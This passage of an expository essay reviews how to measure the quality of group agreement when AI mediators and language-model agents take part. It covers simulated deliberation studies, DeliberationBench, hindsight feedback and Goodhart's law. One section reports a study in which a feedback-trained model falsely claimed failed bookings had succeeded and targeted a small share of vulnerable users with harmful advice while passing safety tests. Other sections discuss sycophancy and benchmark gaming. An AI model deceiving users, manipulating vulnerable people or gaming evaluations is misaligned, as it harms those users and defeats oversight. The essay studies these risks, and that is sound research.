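Ancient Jewish law had a rule that fits this reasoning. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, could convict by a majority of at least two, but had to acquit if all 23 found the defendant guilty. Gunn and colleagues modelled this with error rates from research on juries, assuming that half of defendants are guilty and that judges in a biased trial vote to convict 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, guilt is almost certain after 17 votes to convict, but only about 79% likely after 22 and 59% likely after 23. As they acknowledge, the real judges talked to one another, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

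The model leaves out a weakness of the rule. If a judge convinced of the defendant's guilt saw that the other 22 agreed, he would have to vote for acquittal to secure a conviction.

### Rate, content and hearing

A record of dissent should cover how many people dissent, what they object to and whether they think the group heard them. The cases so far show how little these have to do with one another:

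| Case | Dissent rate | Content of the dissent | Dissenters' view of their hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network congestion | 5% | A serious flaw that nobody has answered | Probably poor |
| Elegant algorithm | 95% | One objection that the group has answered | Probably poor |
| Mammography | 17% | A different reading of the same trials | Unknown |

The weight that the Habermas Machine gave to minority critiques roughly measures content, but not whether the critics thought the revised statement had answered their critiques.

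In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people dissent from their superiors. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one randomly chosen "junior". The groups discussed by text whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. They also told the junior that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay.

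Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a chatbot based on GPT-4o joined the discussion at regular intervals and questioned the majority's view. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell which of the chatbot's points came from the junior. These are the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale:

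| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect the juniors, but it made them feel less safe and more marginalised. Interviews suggest this was partly because some seniors paid little attention to the chatbot ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and the juniors watched the group ignore their own arguments. The juniors also had to decide what to send and then wait for the chatbot's next turn.

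Lee and colleagues conclude that the channel increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. The juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed more (709 characters on average, compared with 578 without AI), but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only about 12 juniors used each version of the system. They were also defending assigned positions, so people with real convictions might react differently.

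The counterarguments show a problem with using dissenters' satisfaction as a marker of a good agreement. Juniors liked the discussion more when the chatbot argued against the majority, although they didn't feel significantly more influential. Across the experiment, the groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The chatbot may have improved the discussion in ways that the decisions don't reflect. But an AI mediator could evidently make dissenters happier with the discussion without making the majority more likely to act on what they said.

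### Dissent by quota

Requiring some dissent, for instance from at least 5% of the group, would not reliably solve the problem of suspicious unanimity, because the easiest way to meet the quota is to find a few people willing to say no. The unanimity formula assumes that a rigged process never produces a dissenter, so a single one reduces the calculated chance of rigging to zero. Someone rigging the process who knew this would make sure to include one.

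Groups have long appointed devil's advocates for more honest reasons. According to the research that Lee and colleagues review, these advocates often don't believe what they argue, can't represent objections that others keep to themselves, and may become unpopular when they challenge powerful members. An AI system in this role avoids the unpopularity, but it could write a polished minority report that represents nobody's views.

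The IETF's rule partly solves this problem, because the chair considers the objection rather than the person making it. A devil's advocate who noticed that the new protocol would congest the network would have helped the group, whatever the motive. Asking dissenters for their reasons, as the chair asked the 100 recruits, exposes those who have none. But the recruits failed only because they had nothing prepared. With a chatbot's help, each could have sent a different, well-informed reply within minutes.

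If a group has to address every objection, an opponent with an AI system could hold up any decision by submitting hundreds of plausible ones. The group could combine duplicates and answer each distinct objection once, but somebody would still have to read them all and judge which were distinct. If the chair gave that job to another AI system, that system's owner would have considerable influence over which objections the group saw.

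Low dissent is no easier to interpret, since people may keep quiet because they agree or because they are afraid. In studies of conformity, people in the minority often go along with the majority in public while still disagreeing in private. Minority views also tend to disappear when language models discuss something with one another, although fear is a less likely explanation there. Birch's dissent rate of 2% leaves out the 18 people who stopped answering.

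Someone other than the chairman could find out what those 18 think by sending everyone a confidential questionnaire a few weeks later. If 20 people now reject the closure, the meeting probably silenced most of them. If only two do, and the others say that they have changed their minds or don't much mind, the original figure was about right. The questionnaire would have to be truly confidential, which is difficult in a small group because a distinctive opinion can identify the person who holds it. If Birch has only one baker, for example, a complaint about early-morning flour deliveries would reveal who wrote it.

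## Simulated discussions: agreement among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a copy of a language model instructed to take part in a discussion as a particular person. Such agents hardly ever go quiet the way Birch's 18 did. Some researchers use groups of agents to preview how the public would deliberate, without paying to host people in a hotel for a weekend. Others are building agents to attend discussions on behalf of people who can't. In both cases somebody will treat the agents' agreement as evidence of what people would agree on, so it matters whether the markers still mean the same thing when the speakers are agents.

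### Replaying a hundred groups

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) had agents repeat 100 online discussions in which small groups of people had worked on the Wason card selection task. In this task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. The group has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The share of participants with the right answer rose from 11% before the discussion to 33% afterwards.

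Current models solve this puzzle far more often than people do, so Shao gave each agent one participant's initial answer, told it to argue from that answer, and repeated it at every turn. Agents could speak or pass. They didn't receive the solution, and they learned the others' answers only from the discussion. In the main experiment, they all ran on one DeepSeek model, either in chat mode or in a reasoning mode that works through a problem before answering.

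To compare agents with people, Shao needed to know how often the human groups had reached full consensus, meaning that everyone's final answer was identical. The rate depended on the scoring rule:

| Whose answers count | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, using the last answer on record | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only those that people actually submitted at the end | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only those of people who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
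| Everyone's, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carol settle on A and 7, while Dan never posts and the record still shows his initial choice of A and 4. The group is unanimous if only people who posted count, but not if Dan's initial answer counts too. About a fifth of the participants never posted, so excluding them can more than double the agreement rate.

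Only 0.2% of agents stayed silent, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke. The rate of full consensus in these groups was 51.1% for people, 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% for agents in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, and these groups were smaller than the rest (3.2 members on average, compared with 4.4). But the submitted answers from 98 groups show almost the same gaps between people and agents, 34 percentage points for chat mode and 44 for reasoning mode. The agents' discussions normally stopped once they agreed, and letting them continue made little difference.

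The evidence from a second model is weaker. Groups of agents running on Qwen3-14B reached full consensus 65.7% of the time. Shao compares this with the human rate of 24%, but 65.7% is not far above the 52% or 57% that the other rules give.

### Agreement on the wrong cards

The puzzle has a right answer, so Shao could also check what the agents had agreed on. As a control, some agents had the same number of turns but saw no messages from the others. These are percentages of all 100 groups:

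| Cards and mode | Other agents' messages | Agree on the right cards | Agree on wrong cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, chat | Hidden | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Original, chat | Visible | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Original, reasoning | Hidden | 91.0 | 0 |
| Original, reasoning | Visible | 88.3 | 11.7 |
| Reworded, chat | Visible | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Reworded, reasoning | Visible | 24.7 | 74.0 |

In chat mode, seeing the other agents' messages raised the rate of full consensus from 31% to 87%, and nearly half of the increase was agreement on a wrong answer. In reasoning mode, most groups would have agreed without any discussion, because the agents had each abandoned their assigned answers and solved the puzzle on their own.

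The reworded version replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic, so that agents couldn't rely on recognising a famous puzzle. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. The new version is less natural, which may explain some of the errors. Shao didn't run the hidden-message control on it, so the agents may have misled one another or made the same mistake separately. Copies of one model probably share many mistakes, which makes their unanimity even weaker evidence than that of witnesses at a biased line-up. (Human agreement wasn't reliable either. Of the 24 groups that agreed under the strictest scoring rule, 13 were wrong.)

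Agents don't always agree too readily. In a supplement, Shao used agents to simulate a classroom discussion in which 20 Japanese students, in five groups, considered the ethics of using AI in hiring. Students who had looked for jobs began with different opinions from those who hadn't, and the discussion closed most of the gap. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents' discussion closed only about a third as much of the gap. With so few students and one run of each version, the difference could be due to chance. If it holds up, subtracting 34 points won't correct every simulated consensus rate, because the direction of the error depends on the question.

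### Debates and monologues

The hidden-message control works even for questions with no known correct answer, which include most policy questions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used the control with six models and eight questions from South Korean national surveys, such as whether to tackle environmental problems through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts.

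The agents, which had the profiles of fictional Koreans, represented the public poorly even before any discussion. With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the share of agents choosing an option differed from the real share in the same demographic group by an average of 29 percentage points. The agents also disagreed with each other much less than real people did. On three environmental questions, two agents of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same first and second options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

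The researchers then put six agents in each discussion, three on each side, and had each agent speak once per round for three rounds. They privately surveyed the agents on which side they were on before the discussion and after every round. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides. When the researchers reran the discussions as "sealed monologues", in which agents saw only their own earlier messages, 39% to 44% changed sides. In five of the six models, the average final split after monologues was within half an agent of the average after discussions. On housing support, for example, GPT-6-sol's groups went from three against three to an average of 5.70 agents on one side after discussions and 5.55 after monologues.

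The starting split also had little effect. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended up with similar splits whether the agents began evenly divided or all on one side. They moved towards the option most agents had chosen when surveyed alone, so this convergence reflects the model's existing leanings more than any exchange of arguments.

Jang and colleagues also repeated the survey question without letting the agents speak in between. This changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers, and 5% to 30% across the models, but the groups stayed close to an even split. As in Converse's panel, switches in one direction largely cancelled switches in the other. Random switching therefore explains some of the turnover but not the drift to one side. The drift occurred only when agents produced arguments, whether or not they had an audience.

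Other agents' messages had some effect. The results of individual debates differed from the matching monologues by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. On the question about penalties, which divided GPT-6-sol's agents most evenly, the excess was 1.2 agents out of six.

None of this was apparent from the quality of the discussion. Jang and colleagues had two other language models score debates on parts of the Discourse Quality Index and count the reasons that agents gave. They compared ordinary debates with debates in which the prompt had fixed the agents' positions, so that none of them moved:

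| | Ordinary debates | Fixed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who changed sides | 47% | 0% |
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Appeal to the common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Response to others' points (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents who gave reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

Small differences in justification scores mean little, because two people who scored a sample of the messages agreed only slightly better than chance on that scale (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much better on respect (0.64), and the debates with fixed positions scored clearly higher on it. An evaluator who relied on these scores would have preferred those debates, even though nothing said in them changed a vote.

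### One line in the prompt

The researchers made agents less likely to change sides by adding a single line to each agent's first speaking prompt, naming the side it supported. When the line restated the agent's own survey answer, the share of agents who changed sides fell from 40–49% to 0–15%, depending on the model. The line also worked when the researchers had assigned the side, though less well in some models. In Shao's experiment, by contrast, repeating the assigned answer at every turn didn't prevent agents from agreeing, perhaps because a puzzle's logic influences agents more than a policy preference does.

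The line seems to have worked through the messages the agents wrote afterward. When the researchers deleted an agent's own messages from the transcript before the final survey, between 14% and 65% of the agents with restated answers changed sides. These agents had no memory beyond the text in the prompt, so an operator could make their answers more durable at a retest by choosing which of their old messages to include.

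Resistance to counter-persuasion was just as easy to alter. The researchers showed 498 agents per model an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 18% switched when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 75% when it had no stated source. When the prompt presented it as the agent's own previous message, 93% switched. Swedish participants in the choice blindness experiments also moved towards views they wrongly took to be their own, but they rejected about half of the false answers.

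### Agents in a real deliberative poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two partly finished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of people who had answered its first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming among those who took a side, with the lowest and highest of the six models for the agents:

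| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Agents in debates | 28.7–89.0 | 34.0–63.3 | 30.6–49.1 |
| Agents in monologues | 30.5–89.4 | 31.1–68.1 | 27.9–48.6 |

The panel recommended resuming construction, but all six models ended with a majority for halting it. The models correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but this doesn't explain the mismatch, because giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel. Telling agents their respondent's real first answer brought the results closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents then took the side they had been told to take.

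The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, who exchanged only three short messages each, while the panel spent three days with experts and moderators. The panel's steady 59% also results from the scoring rule. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, and support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel. A simulation could match all three figures in the table's first row and still miss the main change, which was that many panel members made up their minds.

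### Trying the controls on people

These controls are easy to run with agents because a researcher can delete everything and start again. People remember the first discussion, so the researcher has to divide them at random into separate groups, but most of the controls would still work with people.

For the high street, the organiser could give some participants the same leaflet and have them write down their thoughts alone while the others talk. If 80% of those writing alone also came to accept the closure, the discussion probably didn't produce the agreement. The people who read one another's opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments, and those who answered written questions in the study by Li and colleagues, were similar comparison groups.

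Asking everyone the question twice before the discussion would show how many people change their answers for no particular reason. The two surveys should be a few days apart, because people who remember their first answer tend to repeat it. The organiser could also remind a random half of the participants of their original answers just before the final vote. If far fewer people changed sides in that half than in the other, some of the apparent convergence would depend on people forgetting their original answers.

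Rewording the question is harder with a group that has already agreed to close the street, because its members can't come to the question fresh. But the organiser could ask half of the supporters whether they accept "closing the high street to cars" and the other half whether they accept "keeping the high street for people on foot". A large difference in acceptance between the two halves would suggest that the supporters had agreed on a phrase rather than on the closure itself.

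Matching participation is easy because it only requires reporting the result under more than one rule. Birch's 80 supporters are 80% of the group but 98% of the 82 people still answering at the end.

### Sending an agent to the meeting

Another question is whether an agent that represents a particular person should change its mind at all. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies an old distinction from political theory to AI representatives. A delegate acts as the people it represents would, while a trustee follows its own judgment of what is best. An agent that drops its user's objection after hearing a good argument may be a good trustee, but it is a good delegate only if the user would have dropped the objection too.

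Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by whether the group reaches an equivalent outcome when it stands in for a participant. They trained models to write participants' critiques in the Habermas Machine's procedure. Replacing the real critiques with these made little or no difference to participants' agreement with the revised statement, as predicted by a separate model. But they also observed that the mediator disregards unusual critiques, so a representative could omit an objection and still pass this test if the mediator would have ignored it. In one case, a participant feared that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller trained model wrote that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger model did mention the fear. Jarrett and colleagues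 intend such agents for simulation and don't advocate using them to replace accountable people.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins discussions while the user is away. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649), although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words.

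Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agent wrote, or they may never have checked it. Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that their ranking method tends to favour bland statements nobody objects to.

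In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups of people and agents develop shared ways of describing things. A small proportion of agents helped the groups settle on conventions led by people, while an intermediate proportion disrupted agreement. With a high proportion, the groups again reached strong agreement, but on conventions led by the agents.

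Agents can also agree too quickly for their discussion to be informative. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted rules for groups of AI systems. The discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. To create lasting disagreement, the researchers had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Agents then had more influence on the result if they spoke later, or if they were instructed to write more or cooperate less.

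In a further experiment, 746 people tried several ways of setting such a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves and 6.9 when an agent spoke for them. Their own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent did. Some of the 13.9 points would probably have appeared without any discussion, because people rarely divide 100% between four priorities in exactly the same way twice. The experiment had no group that set the budget twice without a discussion, so the similar averages don't show that people change their minds nearly as much when they send an agent.

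## DeliberationBench and hindsight feedback: agreement quality as a score for AI systems

When researchers retest an agreement only to learn about it, nobody has much reason to interfere with the result. That changes once developers use such results to rank or train their AI systems. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a score that compares how a language model shifts its users' views with how deliberative polls shifted participants' views on the same proposals.

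### A standard taken from deliberative polls

The score needs a standard because persuasion can be good for people. Someone who learns how a tax works and changes their mind may be better off, and penalising every change of view would encourage developers to build models that keep opinions fixed. People disagree about which changes are improvements, but Hewitt and colleagues hope that people can agree on a procedure. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax might both accept that balanced briefings, discussion with the other side and questions to rival experts are a fair way to change someone's mind. If a model moves people in the same directions as that procedure did, its influence is less worrying.

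The researchers used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. Three were America in One Room events, including the Dallas weekend, and the fourth was a forum on how AI chatbots should behave. From these they took 65 proposals on 12 topics, leaving out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the poll. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online for an experiment:

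1. Participants rate the proposals on one randomly chosen topic from 0 to 10.
2. Three quarters of them discuss the topic with one of six language models, and the rest chat to the model about travel. Each person sends between 2 and 10 messages.
3. Everyone rates the proposals again.
4. For each proposal, the researchers compare the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the poll.

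The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all date from 2025. They had no instructions to persuade anyone, because the aim was to test their ordinary behaviour.

The two sets of shifts tended to go in the same direction. A match as strong as the one on US policy would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the one on chatbots about 1% of the time. The travel group showed no detectable match, so talking to an AI system or answering the questions twice doesn't explain the result. The travel group was especially useful because using a chatbot might change people's views of chatbots, which are the subject of 36 of the 65 proposals listed in the supplement to *DeliberationBench*.

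In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points. After the conversations, the gap was about the same as before, and the overall spread of opinions had grown slightly. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

A model can therefore do well on this score without producing any convergence. Suppose Asha moves from 7 to 9 on closing the high street and Ben moves from 3 to 2. Their average rises by half a point, which might match a deliberative poll perfectly. But the distance between them grows from 4 points to 7.

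The researchers found no reliable differences between the six models' effects on opinion, but with only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, they could have missed moderate differences. Participants' ratings of the conversations differed more. People found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. The two models had similar effects on opinions, so how much people liked talking to a model was evidently a poor guide to its effect on their views.

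### Copying the poll

The poll results and the benchmark's data are public, so a developer could train a model to push users in whichever direction the polls went. Here is an invented example with four proposals, showing average shifts on a ten-point scale:

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Informative chatbot | Coached chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the high street to cars | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
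| Raise parking charges | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Add a bus lane | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Allow night deliveries | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Correlation with the poll | | 0.63 | 1 |

The informative chatbot lowers support for the bus lane because it tells people about roadworks that the council announced after the poll. The coached chatbot has the poll's results and gives users whatever arguments will move them the same way. It gets a perfect score and would keep it if it moved people ten times as far, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the shifts.

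Writing about their own project in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They say developers shouldn't train models on the benchmark. They also say a perfect correlation isn't the goal, because a second random sample of the public might have moved differently and a model might know something the organisers left out of the briefing. They would treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning and look into its causes.

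That is a sensible way to use the score, but it may be hard to keep to. The researchers would also like developers to report results on model cards, the documents that describe new AI models. Once journalists and customers compare the figures, a developer has a reason to raise its own, even if nobody trains on the benchmark directly.

The standard itself is also a problem, because the benchmark uses poll results from straight after each event. A model may therefore reproduce opinion shifts from the Dallas weekend that had largely faded ten months later. Using the later answers as the standard wouldn't help much, because so little of the shifts would be left to match.

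### Rating the advice after the purchase

Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they see it, so their judgement depends on what they expect to happen next, and the chatbot has just influenced those expectations. An endorsement rate collected at the end of a meeting has the same weakness.

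Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy in which people learn the consequences of their decision before they judge the advice. Their main setting was an imaginary shop, where a customer might need a television with 8K resolution and only the chatbot could see which of three sets had it. Training on hindsight feedback went like this:

1. The customer asks the chatbot about the products and decides whether to buy one.
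2. A language model acting as a simulator reveals the outcome, for example that the television isn't 8K after all.
3. The customer judges the chatbot's service in the light of that outcome.

Ordinary training leaves out the second step. In both kinds of training, a language model also played the customer.

The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,800 when the cheapest suitable product costs $1,500 scores 0.83.

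After training on ordinary feedback, the small model Llama-2-7B produced false claims that products had certain features. Its satisfaction ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the purchases scored −0.71 on average. After training on hindsight feedback, satisfaction averaged only 0.41, but the purchases averaged 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots based on a slightly newer model. The satisfaction ratings in this table run from 1 to 5, and the regret rate comes from buyers' decisions about whether to return the product:

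| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots look the same on the first measurement but differ on the second, like Alder and Birch with their identical endorsement rates. The experiment also comes closest to testing whether a delayed judgement can serve as a training signal, and the signal worked well. However, the participants were following assigned requirements in an imaginary shop, and the delay lasted only until the outcome was revealed.

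The method works because the simulator has no access to the conversation. A chatbot can convince a customer that a television is 8K, but this doesn't change the simulated television's resolution. That independence seems to matter more than the simulator's skill. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, rather than relying on a model ten times its size, its average purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

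### How far ahead to look

Liang and colleagues also work out how much an evaluator can miss by looking only a limited distance into the future. Suppose that each period counts γ times as much as the one before it, and that the best and worst possible outcomes in any period differ by *R*. If the evaluator sees everything up to period *N*, later events can change the comparison between two systems by at most

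γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and *R* at 1, the limit is 3.1 if the evaluator looks as far as period 10 and 0.05 if the evaluator looks as far as period 50. The largest possible difference over all periods is 10.

The formula gives some support to long retests, but it assumes that later periods matter steadily less. An agreement to close the high street could look fine for three years and then fail when the last butcher moves out. People who expect to live in the town for decades may not want to discount that failure.

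A simulated judgement of an agreement would also be much harder to trust than one about a television. The shop's simulator only has to look up whether the set is 8K. A simulator for the high street would have to forecast a year of trade, traffic and deliveries, show the forecast to Birch's supporters and ask whether they still accept the closure. If the forecast were too optimistic about trade, training would lead an AI mediator to steer groups towards closure, even though it can't alter the forecast, because those agreements would get the best later ratings.

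Even a good forecast would miss much of what a real retest measures, because over a year people forget arguments, hear new ones from their neighbours and lose interest. If a language model also played the supporters, their later judgements might mostly reflect the model's own leanings, as the Korean agents' votes did. A simulation can suggest that people would regret an agreement if trade collapsed, but finding out whether they still support it a year later requires asking them then.

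### Two users in a hundred

Unlike the shop's customers, who eventually learn the truth, many people who rate a chatbot never do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had ordinary safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's attempt to book a trip failed, but the user did not see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users wanted approval for habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

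Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encourage their drug use, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared without such obvious clues.

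This is a serious problem for any marker that researchers report as an average. An AI mediator that talks privately to 1,000 people could reason honestly with 980 of them and manipulate the other 20. Average durability and the average number of reasons would hardly change, but those 20 votes could turn 49% support into 51%.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to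 detect.

Having the model write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much either. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers warn that such text may not show how a model reaches its answer. In that respect, it resembles the explanations that people in Sweden gave for opinions they had never held.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore can't show how common such users are, but it does show that a model can learn to identify them in training even when they are uncommon.

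### Four ways for a marker to fail

A lucky retest and a manipulative chatbot can both produce a misleading score, but they call for different remedies. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimising a measure can stop it from tracking the goal. The same marker can fail in several of these ways at once, but each way is easiest to see in a different marker.

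**Regressional failure** occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a mediator and keeps the one with the highest retention share. The true shares average 40% and typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points, and measurement error typically adds or subtracts another 10. The winner's measured share will be about 75%, but its true share will be about 58%. Testing the winner again on new groups would reveal the difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest of the four to beat, because an evaluator who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

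**Extremal failure** happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. In ordinary groups, people who shift less under counter-persuasion may well understand the issue better. But the people who shift least of all are dogmatists, who behave like the language model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained only to resist persuasion. This failure would be hard to predict from data on ordinary groups.

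**Causal failure** occurs when someone raises a measure directly and the goal doesn't improve with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better only because informative answers are longer. A model that learns to favor length will then produce longer answers that are no better. Stated reasons can fail as a measure of agreement quality in the same way. Careful discussion gives people more reasons and also improves their agreement, but if a mediator supplies the reasons directly, people can state more of them without their agreement being any better.

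**Adversarial failure** happens when someone with a different goal exploits the measure. If evaluators treat remaining dissent as a good sign, a property company that wants the high street closed could recruit a few token opponents of the closure.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The boundaries between categories can also be blurred. For example, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users behaved much as an adversary would, even though nobody wanted it to manipulate people and training only reinforced whatever earned a thumbs-up.

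The categories also don't show how much damage to expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this with a simple model:

measure = goal + error

If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. But if enormous errors are common enough compared with enormous successes, the highest scores go with worse results than slightly lower scores do.

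Cheating is one source of enormous errors. Suppose 990 mediators honestly achieve retention shares of up to 75%, and 10 others get above 90% by sending people reminders just before the retest. An evaluator who picks the top 10 will get only the cheats. In the top 20, the cheats rank above the 10 best honest mediators, so higher scores go with worse agreements.

### Keeping the measure out of reach

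Demand for scores like these is growing. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should help large numbers of people deliberate, and calls on researchers to replace measures of engagement and user satisfaction with benchmarks of deliberative quality. It suggests several candidates, including the Discourse Quality Index, the Deliberative Reason Index, gains in knowledge, and scores for agreement between political opponents. The list does not include a retest, a test against opposing arguments, or a record of dissent.

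They also warn that an AI system could manufacture consensus through persuasion, without the learning that makes agreement valuable. Yet they want the benchmarks to include consensus formation, and a persuasive system could score very well on that measure.

One precaution is to withhold some markers from the system during training. For example, a developer could train a mediator on endorsement and use a retest months later only to check the result. This works as long as the results don't influence what the developer does next. If the developer keeps replacing versions that fail until one passes, they are selecting for the withheld marker by trial and error. If each bad mediator has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The final test should therefore use new groups, and the developer should get few attempts.

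DeliberationBench could use new polls in the same way, and it needs them anyway because old results go out of date. If the organisers kept a new poll's results secret until researchers had tested the current models on its proposals, developers couldn't train those models to copy the results.

Random audits would make expensive measurements more practical. Retesting every group a year later would cost too much, but an evaluator could retest a few groups, chosen at random after their discussions had ended so that the mediator could not have treated them differently.

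Small audits would often miss harm to a small minority. If a mediator manipulates 2% of people, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. With 150 people, the chance falls to 5%. Even when the sample includes a manipulated person, the auditor may not recognise the problem, because that person can be satisfied with the result. A more direct test is to present the mediator with two nearly identical people, one of whom seems easier to influence, and compare what it tells them. Williams and colleagues did this with their chatbot, which gave the two users different advice.

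Kroner Dale and colleagues plan a cheaper check for DeliberationBench, in which simulated users would screen each new model and researchers would recruit real people only if the simulation flagged something unusual. If a model influenced simulated users normally but real people badly, it would never be tested on real people. Running some of the human experiments at random, regardless of the simulation's results, would give researchers a chance of catching such a model.

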